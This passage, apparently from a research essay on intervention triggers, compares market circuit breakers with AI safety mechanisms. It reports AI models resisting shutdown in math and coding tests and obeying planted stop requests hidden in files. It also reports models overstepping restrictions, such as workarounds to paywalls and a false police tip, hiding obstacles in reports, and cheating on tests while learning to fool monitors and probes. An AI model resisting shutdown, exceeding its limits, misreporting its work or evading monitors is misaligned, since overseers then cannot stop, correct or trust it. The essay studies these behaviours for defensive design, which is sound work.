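Routing gives people less reason to avoid the trigger than a refusal would. Suppose Fable 5 would complete 90 percent of a type of task and Opus 4.8 would complete 70 percent. A refusal then lowers the user's chance of getting the task done by 90 percentage points, while routing to Opus 4.8 lowers it by 20. The user is also the one most likely to adapt, by rewording a request or moving to another company's model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the head of a company that routes requests between models said his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Anthropic then announced changes that would cut interventions on medical and biology questions by 85 percent, and on cybersecurity by roughly 60 percent per session for some users. So a trigger can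 fire far less often because its owner has adjusted it, even if the requests are as dangerous as before.

### A shutdown in the middle of a math test

The best-known shutdown test comes from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organization. They reported results in 2025 and published the full paper in 2026. As Thorstad describes it, thirteen models worked through a list of math problems and ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

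These models had instructions to finish the problems but none to allow the shutdown. When the user's message told them to allow it, resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 percent when the message added that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, and to 2 percent only when the instruction put shutdown above every other instruction.

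*The Law of Stop* also cites Schlatter's finding that most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. An operator might have expected the opposite, because developers usually put their most important rules in the system prompt.

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about dangerous systems from these results. The experiment used a single task, nothing in it would have caused serious harm, and one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance that remained under the clearer instructions.

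### Reruns with clearer instructions

Google DeepMind's interpretability team suggested that conflicting instructions explained the behavior more simply than a drive to survive. The models were told to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, but not which instruction took priority. The team built its own version of the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of five conditions.

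| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown warning appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus notice that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the task is finished | 100% |

The DeepMind team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to hand in answers early. The 7 percent in the first row therefore does not mean that Gemini resisted, in Schlatter's sense, in the other 93 percent.

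In the fourth condition, the harshest test for a survival drive, the model read that its operators would wipe it, and it still complied every time. The team also ran o3 and o4-mini 500 times each with the clarified instructions and saw no resistance. If a model truly resisted at rate *r*, the chance of seeing no resistance in 500 runs would be (1 − *r*)^500, which falls below 5 percent once *r* exceeds about 0.6 percent. So the result rules out frequent but not rare resistance under those instructions.

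The reruns did not include Grok 4, the model that had resisted shutdown most after clearer instructions. An instruction that insists on shutdown also makes it obvious what the test measures, so a model might comply because it recognizes the test.

Even if the explanation is right, it only partly answers the concern, since an agent that keeps working because it was told to finish still does not stop. An operator can tell the agent that a shutdown she anticipates takes priority over its task, but she cannot write such a rule for every restriction the agent might meet.

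### Stop requests during ordinary work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) turns recordings of ordinary programming work into shutdown tests, because one math test cannot show how often models ignore a stop request in everyday work. The software cuts a recording off at some point, inserts a stop request and asks a model for its next response. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or check a digital signature to confirm that the request comes from its operator.

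They tested seven models on 50 recordings from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified, which contains bugs to fix in real software; Terminal-Bench 2, which contains command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, which contains sessions recorded by working developers. They used six wordings of the request at ten positions in each recording, which gave 63,000 responses.

Models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of cases on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. These rates are far below the 2025 rates, but the models and tasks differ, and every model here had read instructions that listed stopping as an option.

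Biyani and colleagues had also run the six requests as plain text, with no named operator and no signature, 300 times per model on each of the two benchmarks. In another experiment without signatures, they hid a stop request in a file or database result that the agent read during its task. An agent should ignore such a request, because anyone able to edit the file could have written it. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench.

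| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

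With no way to check who sent a shutdown request, the models that most reliably obeyed genuine requests also tended to obey planted ones. Almost anyone with access to Gemini's files could switch it off, whereas Qwen ignored every planted request and nearly half of the genuine ones. Every planted request was worded as an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer. Among genuine requests, agents resisted that wording least, so planted requests with other wordings might have stopped fewer agents.

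The signature check alone may not explain the results in the first column. The instructions that introduced it also named the trusted operator, defined stopping as an action and added a reminder to each request. The DeepMind team did something similar when it explained to models how to comply.

In 77 percent of the 502 non-compliant responses in the runs without signatures, the agent carried on with its task without registering a refusal or a delay. An operator who searched a log for refusals would miss most of the non-compliant responses.

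### The reasons agents gave

A separate model sorted the non-compliant responses in the main runs by the agent's stated reason. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious (39 percent). Most of these responses came from Qwen, and few included the signature check that would have shown whether the request was genuine. On SWE-bench, 52 percent gave no reason, 14 percent mentioned that the work was nearly finished, and 12 percent put the task first. Biyani and colleagues caution that a stated reason does not establish why the agent continued.

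The timing of the request gives some independent support to these reasons. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 percent for requests near the start of a recording to 1.2 percent for requests near the end, and DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.6 to 6.1 percent. A drive to finish would produce this pattern, because an agent close to the end has little left to do. But on Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6 to 2.9 percent, largely because the model raised fewer doubts about the sender later on.

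On SWE-chat, 61 percent of non-compliant responses came from agents that checked the signature, received confirmation and still did not stop, so doubt cannot explain their behavior. The scoring inflates this group somewhat, because nearly a fifth of the non-compliant responses agreed to stop but then chose the option for postponing, possibly by mistake.

One request warned that the agent had used 95 percent of its token budget, the amount of text it may process, and told it to stop at once. In the runs without signatures, agents resisted this wording the most, at rates of 21 percent on SWE-bench and 31 percent on Terminal-Bench. Some agents treated the warning as a deadline. Kimi wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". This resembles a fund selling early because it expects a trading halt, although few agents in the main runs gave the deadline as their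 reason.

In both the signature check and the plain-text runs, the shutdown request had already arrived, so neither measured whether an agent would avoid the trigger itself. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would score as fully compliant.

### Restrictions met during real work

Agents meet restrictions far more often than shutdown requests, and a restricted agent still has a task to complete. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models acted on real websites in ways nobody had asked for. In some cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping, either to reach data behind a fee or an access token or to get past limits in its own web-fetching tool. In others, the model ran commands on a server through a software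 flaw or submitted a sensitive form. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia after landing on a web page about the case. The model had been told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The false tip therefore resulted more from a gap in the rules than from a decision to break them. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior.

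We can't tell from Anthropic's cases how often models overstep their limits, because the cases exclude the times when a model met a restriction and stopped. OpenAI measured this in an evaluation it described at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. The evaluation, based on an earlier incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it oversteps its limits. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases when run without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

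GPT-5.6 Sol is also one of the models that almost always stopped when they received a verifiable request to stop. The two results are compatible because a stop request cancels the task, whereas a model that runs into a restriction still has a task to complete and may look for another way to do it. A good score on shutdown tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent will respect a block.

An agent can also respect a block and then hide that it met one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that these models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behavior in a section titled "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially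 reduced the omissions.

Someone who receives a finished report with no mention of the missing file may rely on work that the agent never did. A count of improper actions would not include such omissions, so by that measure alone the new models would have appeared to handle restrictions better. Training could produce these omissions if graders score the report without knowing about the obstacle, because a report that admits a gap then looks worse than one that hides it. Likewise, training a model against the monitor that flags its behavior can hide the behavior instead of ending it.

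### Learned response, persistence or recognition of a test

An agent that does not stop may have learned to keep going because stops lowered its reward during training. Alternatively, it may never have encountered a stop in training, but learned to persist at tasks and so treats the stop as another obstacle. It may also have inferred that it is being tested and that getting past the stop is part of the test.

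In the DeepMind team's last condition, the shutdown came after the task, and all three models complied in every run once they had finished the problems. This is evidence against a drive to survive for its own sake, but it cannot separate persistence from a response learned from lost reward, since either would allow compliance after the task is done. A model that earns 1 point for a completed task would miss that point if stopped halfway through, but would lose nothing by stopping after completion.

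To tell whether lost reward or persistence explains the resistance, a developer would have to vary the training, for example by training two copies of a model on the same tasks and interrupting both equally often. One copy would lose the reward for each interrupted task, and the other would receive compensation for it, as in the proposals for indifferent agents. If only the first copy resisted new stop requests, lost reward would be the cause. If both resisted equally, persistence would be more likely. The shutdown tests described here do not allow this comparison, because they used finished models whose training the testers had not varied.

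Some behavior fits neither explanation well. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, which Thorstad also discusses, models in a fictional office learned that a supervisor planned to shut them down. Most models still acted against a planned replacement when they had no explicit goal and the successor had the same aims. The researchers suspected a mixture of causes, including doubts about whether the scenario was real. In a University of California study reported by Fortune (2026), models acted to preserve other models. The study's researchers suggest that the models may reproduce patterns in human writing about protecting others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

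The explanation that models recognize a test has the most direct evidence, though from a single model. The DeepMind team had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify its own written reasoning from the runs where it did not comply at once, and people checked a sample of the results. When the instructions had not mentioned shutdown in advance, the reasoning in 33 percent of these runs raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. When the instructions had mentioned it, the share was 89 percent. But far fewer runs then involved a failure to comply at once, so the number in which Gemini raised this possibility fell from about 310 in 1,000 to about 140. The team did not report how often Gemini raised it in runs where it complied, so these figures do not establish that suspecting a test made Gemini less likely to stop.

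How a model interprets a stop can also affect whether it complies. A model that takes the stop for a puzzle may try to get past it, while one that suspects a safety test may stop because it thinks the testers want it to. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing that it was being evaluated. The model's lower rate of improper actions may therefore overstate how much its behavior has improved in ordinary use.

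A better test changes only the evidence that the situation is real. Anthropic did this in September 2026 with the transcript of an earlier incident in which a model attacked outside systems during a security exercise. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Believing it was only a test therefore cannot fully explain the model's behavior in that case. Anthropic also notes that the models in these incidents never strayed from the exercise they had been given, which is consistent with persistence at an assigned task. Claude Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a UK government security test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In both exercises the model was instructed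 to attack something, so the results may reveal little about agents doing ordinary office work.

Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to judge how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average scores were 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat, which was about the same as the score for transcripts of real use. If recognizing an evaluation strongly affected compliance in one direction, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench should have similar rates of non-compliance that differ from SWE-chat's. Instead, SWE-bench had the lowest rate and Terminal-Bench the highest. The comparison is rough because the three collections also differ in their tasks and scoring, and the judges' scores may not reflect whether the tested model recognized an evaluation.

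For a closer comparison, a developer could send agents a few genuine stop requests during ordinary use and later replay the same moments as tests. If a model stopped equally often in both cases, recognizing the test would probably explain little of its behavior.

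## What the evidence implies for trigger design

The designer of an automatic intervention chooses the threshold, what the trigger measures, what is lost when the fallback takes over, who knows the rule, whether agents train with the trigger active, and whether they are penalized for setting it off. Evidence from markets and from trained agents agrees on some of these choices but conflicts on others, notably how sensitive a trigger should be and whether to impose a penalty.

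### Distance from normal variation

Vereckey reports that Hui Chen advises regulators to set a circuit breaker's threshold according to the market's underlying volatility. China, where prices swing more, would then have a higher threshold than the United States. The reflection principle can be used to calculate how often ordinary variation would take the price down to a given threshold during the day. With a daily volatility of 1 percent, the price almost never falls by 5 percent. With a volatility of 3 percent, it reaches a 5 percent threshold on about one day in ten and a 7 percent threshold on about one day in fifty.

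The thresholds for US market-wide trading halts do not adjust to volatility. Switching them from points to percentages only kept them from becoming tighter as share prices rose. A 2012 reform made exchanges recalculate the trigger levels daily instead of quarterly, but it also lowered the first threshold from 10 to 7 percent. According to the SEC, the S&P 500 fell by 7 percent within a day only 16 times between 1962 and the review of the March 2020 halts. Four of those falls came within ten days in March 2020.

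Tightening the band led to more trading pauses in single US stocks. The present rule, with its 5 percent band, began to replace the original 10 percent trigger in 2013. Hautsch and Horvath counted 0.57 pauses a year per affected stock under the old rule and 4.6 under the new one. The most volatile fifth of stocks had about twice as many pauses as the others, as expected when calm and volatile stocks share a band.

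Some European exchanges adjust for this. Tradegate BSX's *Information pursuant Stock Exchange Act* describes thresholds that depend on the volatility of each type of instrument. The TRADE's *ESMA firms up rules of engagement amid market turbulence* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) submitted for approval rules that would require exchanges to consider volatility, liquidity and price level.

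Experiments with language models, by contrast, support using sensitive triggers. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on coding problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests, while a monitor looked for cheating. Monitors that caught few cheats did not stop the model from learning to cheat, so Wong and colleagues recommend catching more cheats and accepting more false alarms.

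The conflict arises largely because some false alarms do more harm than others. A needless trading halt locks everyone out of the market and gives them a reason to sell earlier next time, whereas a false alarm in training denies the model the reward for one answer. Wide margins therefore suit interventions that do a lot of harm when triggered needlessly.

### What the trigger measures

Chen also wants regulators to look for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. US exchanges considered a trigger closer to this, which would halt the whole market once enough single stocks had paused. Very few stocks paused before the halts of March 2020, so the exchanges could not judge the idea from those events and left it for later. Such a trigger might not have fired that month, which would fit Chen's view that the market was still working. However, three of the halts came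 so soon after the opening that few stocks had time to pause.

The exchanges kept the S&P 500 as their measure and rejected using a single traded product, such as a fund that tracks the index. A temporary surge of orders can move the price of one product enough to cause a false halt, while an index of 500 companies is much harder to move. But this makes every halt depend on one company's calculation of the index, which had no fully independent backup when the SEC approved the rule.

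A proxy can be accurate at first and still fail against an agent that learns from it. Wong and colleagues tested two realistic monitors: a probe, which reads the model's internal activity, and a judge, a larger language model that reads its answers. They also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70 or 90 percent accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as realistic ones that were equally or more accurate before training, because random errors have no pattern for the model to exploit.

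An answer earns 0.5 points if the code runs and 3 more if it passes the tests, and it loses 3 if the monitor flags it. If the monitor catches 90 percent of cheats, cheating earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. Honest attempts succeed about 35 percent of the time and are wrongly flagged 10 percent of the time, so an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points on average. Cheating earns more once the model has learned to fool the monitor often enough that the monitor catches fewer than 75 percent of cheats.

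Charles Ofria's digital organisms likewise kept passing his test until he measured their behavior outside it.

### What the fallback costs, and who gains from it

A milder fallback gives agents less reason to avoid it, rush to act before it or hide from it. The theory, the market models and the example of routing requests to a weaker AI model all support this. But a milder fallback also protects less, because a short halt or a weaker model leaves more room for harm than a complete stop.

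US exchanges have changed the length of their halts several times. The first two levels stopped trading for one and two hours in 1988, and for 30 minutes and one hour from 1996. The 1998 rules restored maximums of one and two hours, and the 2012 rules cut both halts to 15 minutes. Since 2020, trading in S&P 500 futures has resumed five minutes before a halt ends to give investors a reference price when the stock market reopens.

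Hautsch and Horvath provide some support for short halts. In the single-stock pauses they studied, the prices implied by waiting orders settled soon after the pause began, and they conclude that whether trading pauses matters more than for how long. But all of those pauses lasted five minutes, so we can't determine from their data how short a pause could be.

European exchanges often use an auction as the fallback. Investors keep placing and changing orders for a few minutes, and the exchange then sets the one price that matches as many orders as possible. Zimmermann (2014), in *Price Discovery in European Volatility Interruptions*, studied about 1,800 such auctions on Xetra, a German trading platform, and found that they resolved an average of 36 percent of the earlier price uncertainty. Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020), in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, found that volatility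 was lower after interruptions on EU exchanges in 2016.

In the American data, by contrast, volatility was higher after pauses than after similar price moves without a pause. The studies' different comparisons may explain part of the difference in results. If fear of a halt raises volatility beforehand, comparing only the periods before and after will make the halt appear to end a disturbance that it helped to cause.

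Guillaumie and colleagues also looked at stocks that trade on several exchanges. When the main exchange interrupted trading, the others stayed open, but activity there fell sharply because investors waited for the main exchange's new price. Investors may therefore find it harder than expected to sell on a second market during an interruption, so designers should not count on that market to prevent early selling.

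A fallback that is too attractive causes the opposite problem. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a safety filter that loses points for violations and for changing the controller's actions. Because the filter could avoid these losses by ending episodes early, they added a bonus for every step survived and a penalty for early termination. If the filter would lose half a point per step for another 100 steps, ending the episode avoids a 50-point loss, and a bonus of half a point per step cancels that advantage.

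The designer must also consider what others gain when the trigger fires. The speculators in Shenzhen profited from the price limit itself, and an opponent may benefit when a robot's filter makes the robot back away. Unlike the designer of a reward function, an exchange cannot change these payoffs, but it can base the trigger on a measure that is expensive to move.

### Published, hidden and randomized thresholds

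Guillaumie and colleagues read the trading rules of a sample of EU exchanges and found that only about half disclosed their thresholds. In *Circuit breakers*, a 2016 survey of exchanges worldwide by the World Federation of Exchanges and Goethe University Frankfurt, 92 percent of respondents said they published theirs.

Publishing a threshold lets investors prepare to supply orders when trading stops, but it also lets them anticipate the halt and rush to exit first. Guillaumie and colleagues found no clear evidence that either publishing thresholds or keeping them secret makes markets more stable. This fits Clapham's finding that trading slowed before both public and secret thresholds.

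European practice is moving toward publication. Xetra now publishes the price range for each security, according to Deutsche Börse's *Protective Mechanisms*. ESMA's 2025 proposal would require every exchange to disclose a standard set of information, according to CMS's *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies*.

Exchanges do randomize when the fallback ends. A Xetra interruption lasts at least two minutes and then generally ends at a random moment, so a trader cannot safely wait until the last second to withdraw a misleading order. If the price is still too far away, Deutsche Börse extends the auction until staff end it. These rules protect the reopening price but do not address the rush before the interruption.

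Guillaumie and colleagues note that randomizing the trigger itself could weaken the magnet effect, but exchange records cannot be used to test this. Ackert and colleagues used a random breaker in their laboratory markets but had no fixed trigger for comparison.

Theory gives conditional support for randomizing triggers. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules whose subjects can change what the rule measures, for example by retaking a test. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) identifies conditions under which the best random rule beats the best fixed one, but warns that regulation may restrict random decisions. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) shows that a random rule is unstable unless the decision-maker can commit to it, and proposes adding noise to the measurements instead.

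A mild fallback reduces an agent's incentive to rush, but it also makes a random threshold less effective as a deterrent. For example, a furnace controller might gain 1 point for each degree of heat and lose 6 points if the furnace shuts down. If the threshold is known to be 100 degrees, the controller runs just below 100. If the designer instead draws the threshold at random between 98 and 102 for each run, every degree above 98 adds a 25 percent chance of shutdown. The expected loss of 1.5 points per degree exceeds the 1-point gain, so the controller stays at 98 and the factory loses 2 degrees of useful heat. If a shutdown took away only 3 points, the expected loss would be 0.75 points per degree, and the controller would push on to 102 and trigger the shutdown every time.

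Keeping a trigger secret offers little protection against an agent that is trained with the trigger in place. Wong's model saw only the reward, never the probe or its scores, and still learned to change its internal activity so that the probe missed its cheating.

### Penalties for setting off the trigger

When a safety filter moves every unsafe action to the nearest safe one, many different unsafe actions can end in the same safe action and earn the same reward. The agent then can't learn from the reward which of them were nearly safe. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction restores this information.

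Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) tested four penalty weights in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. The table shows the average results for agents trained with A2C, a policy-gradient method. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Task and result | No penalty | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadying a drone: interventions | 200 | 162 | 98 | 64 | 80 |
| Steadying a drone: return | −66 | −50 | −53 | −50 | −52 |
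| Running a heat pump and battery: interventions | 17 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Running a heat pump and battery: return | −14.1 | −14.1 | −13.9 | −13.7 | −13.4 |
| Steering around obstacles: interventions | 57 | 66 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Steering around obstacles: return | −19 | −22 | −41 | −50 | −56 |

The penalty worked for the drone and the heat pump, but in the obstacle task interventions rose and returns fell. In that task, an obstacle always stands between start and goal, so the best route runs along the edge of what the filter allows. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of weighing the task against safety. A penalty can also lower returns when there are almost no interventions to prevent. Pendulum agents trained with a different algorithm almost never set off the filter even without a penalty, yet a penalty weight of 2 worsened their average return from −12 to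 −45.

Raising the penalty automatically until violations stop carries a similar risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) tested this method as a baseline on a navigation map, with three training runs per setting. As the penalty's adjustment rate rose from 0.01 to 0.15, the average return fell from 0.607 to 0.405, 0.203 and 0. The last three averages are almost exactly two thirds, one third and none of the first. This suggests that one, then two, then all three runs failed completely while the others were unharmed, although the averages alone would look like a gradual loss.

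With language models, the greater danger is that penalties train the model to evade the monitor. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, the model learned to cheat despite small penalties. Larger penalties reduced cheating but increased the pressure to fool the monitor. When the monitor was a judge, 29 percent of cheating answers included explanations after the code, up from 5 percent without a monitor, and these explanations made the judge more likely to miss the cheat. When the penalty rose with the probe's score and had twice the weight of a correct answer, 40 percent of runs collapsed, with the model giving only wrong answers while shifting its internal activity away from what the probe detected.

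Wong and colleagues also tried dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them. When a probe flagged the answers, the model no longer changed its internal activity, but it still learned cheats that the probe had missed from the start. Dropping answers flagged by a judge did not help. Orseau and Armstrong's warning about discarded episodes applies here, because the cheats that remain in the training data are the ones that escaped flagging.

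The robot and language-model results are compatible. An agent can avoid a penalty either by behaving safely or by escaping detection, so training will tend to favor whichever is easier. A drone cannot change its measured position without actually moving, but a language model can easily add a reassuring comment to its code. Penalties are therefore safest when the agent has no easy way to influence the measurement except by behaving safely.

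Triggers also work better when agents can get reward without cheating. In Wong's experiment, every unmonitored run on hard problems ended in cheating, but only 60 percent did when the training set included easier problems. Wagener and colleagues' theorem similarly requires that an acceptable action be available in every state.

### Training with the intervention in place

Agents trained under a filter without a penalty often still need the filter later, as the docking and drone experiments showed. *CBF-RL* (2025) found the same in a navigation task, but agents trained with both a filter and a reward for staying safe reached their goal without the filter.

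Leaving the filter out of training also causes problems, as with the jerking drones. Wu and colleagues consider it critical to use the same filter during and after training, so that the policy learns to avoid needless corrections. Overall, the robot evidence favors training with the filter and a moderate penalty, then keeping the filter on. For language models, a monitor used in training becomes less trustworthy afterwards, so developers should keep at least one monitor out of training.

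Traders' familiarity with a trigger rule matters, even though exchanges cannot train the traders. One reason the SEC gave for leaving the rule for halts near the opening unchanged was that market participants were used to it, and a new rule would add uncertainty.

### An audit with three tests

An auditor can test whether agents respond to a trigger by removing it, moving it, and comparing behavior near the live threshold with behavior near a placebo threshold. The following example uses invented numbers. A company gives each episode of an AI agent's work a risk score from 0 to 100, and a weaker model takes over when the score reaches 80. The auditor counts episodes by the highest score each reached.

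| Highest score | Episodes | Predicted from other ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 72 to 74 | 214 | |
| 74 to 76 | 207 | |
| 76 to 78 | 191 | |
| 78 to 80 | 300 | 180 |
| 80 to 82 | 62 | 168 |
| 82 to 84 | 142 | 156 |
| 84 to 86 | 145 | |
| 86 to 88 | 131 | |

A straight line through the five ranges farther from the threshold predicts 180 episodes just below it, but there are 300. Chance would typically shift a count of 180 by about √180, or 13, so an excess of 120 is far too large to be luck. The two ranges just above the threshold are short by 106 and 14 episodes, the same 120 in total. Episodes that would have crossed the threshold seem to have ended up just below it. An unexplained excess above the threshold would instead suggest that agents were trying to trigger the intervention.

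The placebo test repeats the calculation at a score that triggers nothing, such as 70. If the range just below 70 contains 243 episodes, close to the 240 expected from neighboring ranges, the scoring method does not create such clusters everywhere. But it might still create one at 80, for example if the program that computes the score treats 80 as a special value.

The company can test whether the trigger causes the cluster by moving the trigger. If it lowers the threshold to 70 and the cluster moves to just below 70, the trigger is the cause. Lowering the threshold keeps the protection in place during the test. A trained agent will not notice the change by itself, so the company has to tell it about the new threshold or train it further. If the cluster moves as soon as the agent reads the new rule, the agent is reasoning about the rule. If it moves only after more training, the agent has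 learned from its rewards.

Removing the trigger is riskier and should be done in a closed test environment. Running the same agent without the trigger shows whether it depends on the fallback. Training a second copy without the trigger shows what the agent would have done if the rule had not existed.

Markets have provided all three comparisons. When Korea widened its price limit, 12 percent became a placebo threshold. Guillaumie and colleagues explain that American regulators introduced single-stock pauses in stages, which let Brogaard and Roshak compare stocks that had the rule with stocks that did not yet have it. The permanent US rule requires exchanges to send the SEC a report within six months of any market-wide halt and to review the rule after any fall of more than 5 percent, so the reviews cover near misses as well as halts.

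### Telling safe avoidance from gaming

The cluster of 300 episodes could reflect safer work or merely lower scores. To find out which, the auditor needs to know how many episodes caused real harm, such as deleted files or leaked data.

Suppose that, with the trigger removed, harm occurs in 5 percent of episodes that score just below 80 and 20 percent of those just above. If the 120 extra episodes really became safer, about 15 of the 300 episodes just below 80 should cause harm. If only their scores changed, about 180 × 0.05 + 120 × 0.20 = 33 should. A count of 31 would point to gaming. A count of 24 would suggest that about half of the extra episodes were gamed, but chance could easily shift the count by five, so the true share might be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters. If harm were about equally common on both sides of 80, the test could not separate the two explanations, and the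 threshold would also be in the wrong place.

A second monitor of the same type is a poor substitute for counting harm. After Wong's model trained against one judge, that judge's accuracy dropped by 43 percent, and the accuracy of three judges the model had never trained against dropped by 30 to 34 percent. The company should therefore measure harm by outcomes and never use that measure as a reward.

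Counting episodes near the threshold also misses agents that learn to push their scores far below it. If an agent learns to make a dangerous action score 20 instead of 90, there will be no cluster of episodes just below the threshold of 80. The auditor should also check a random sample of low-scoring episodes for harm, and compare the rate of harm with the rate for agents trained without the trigger.
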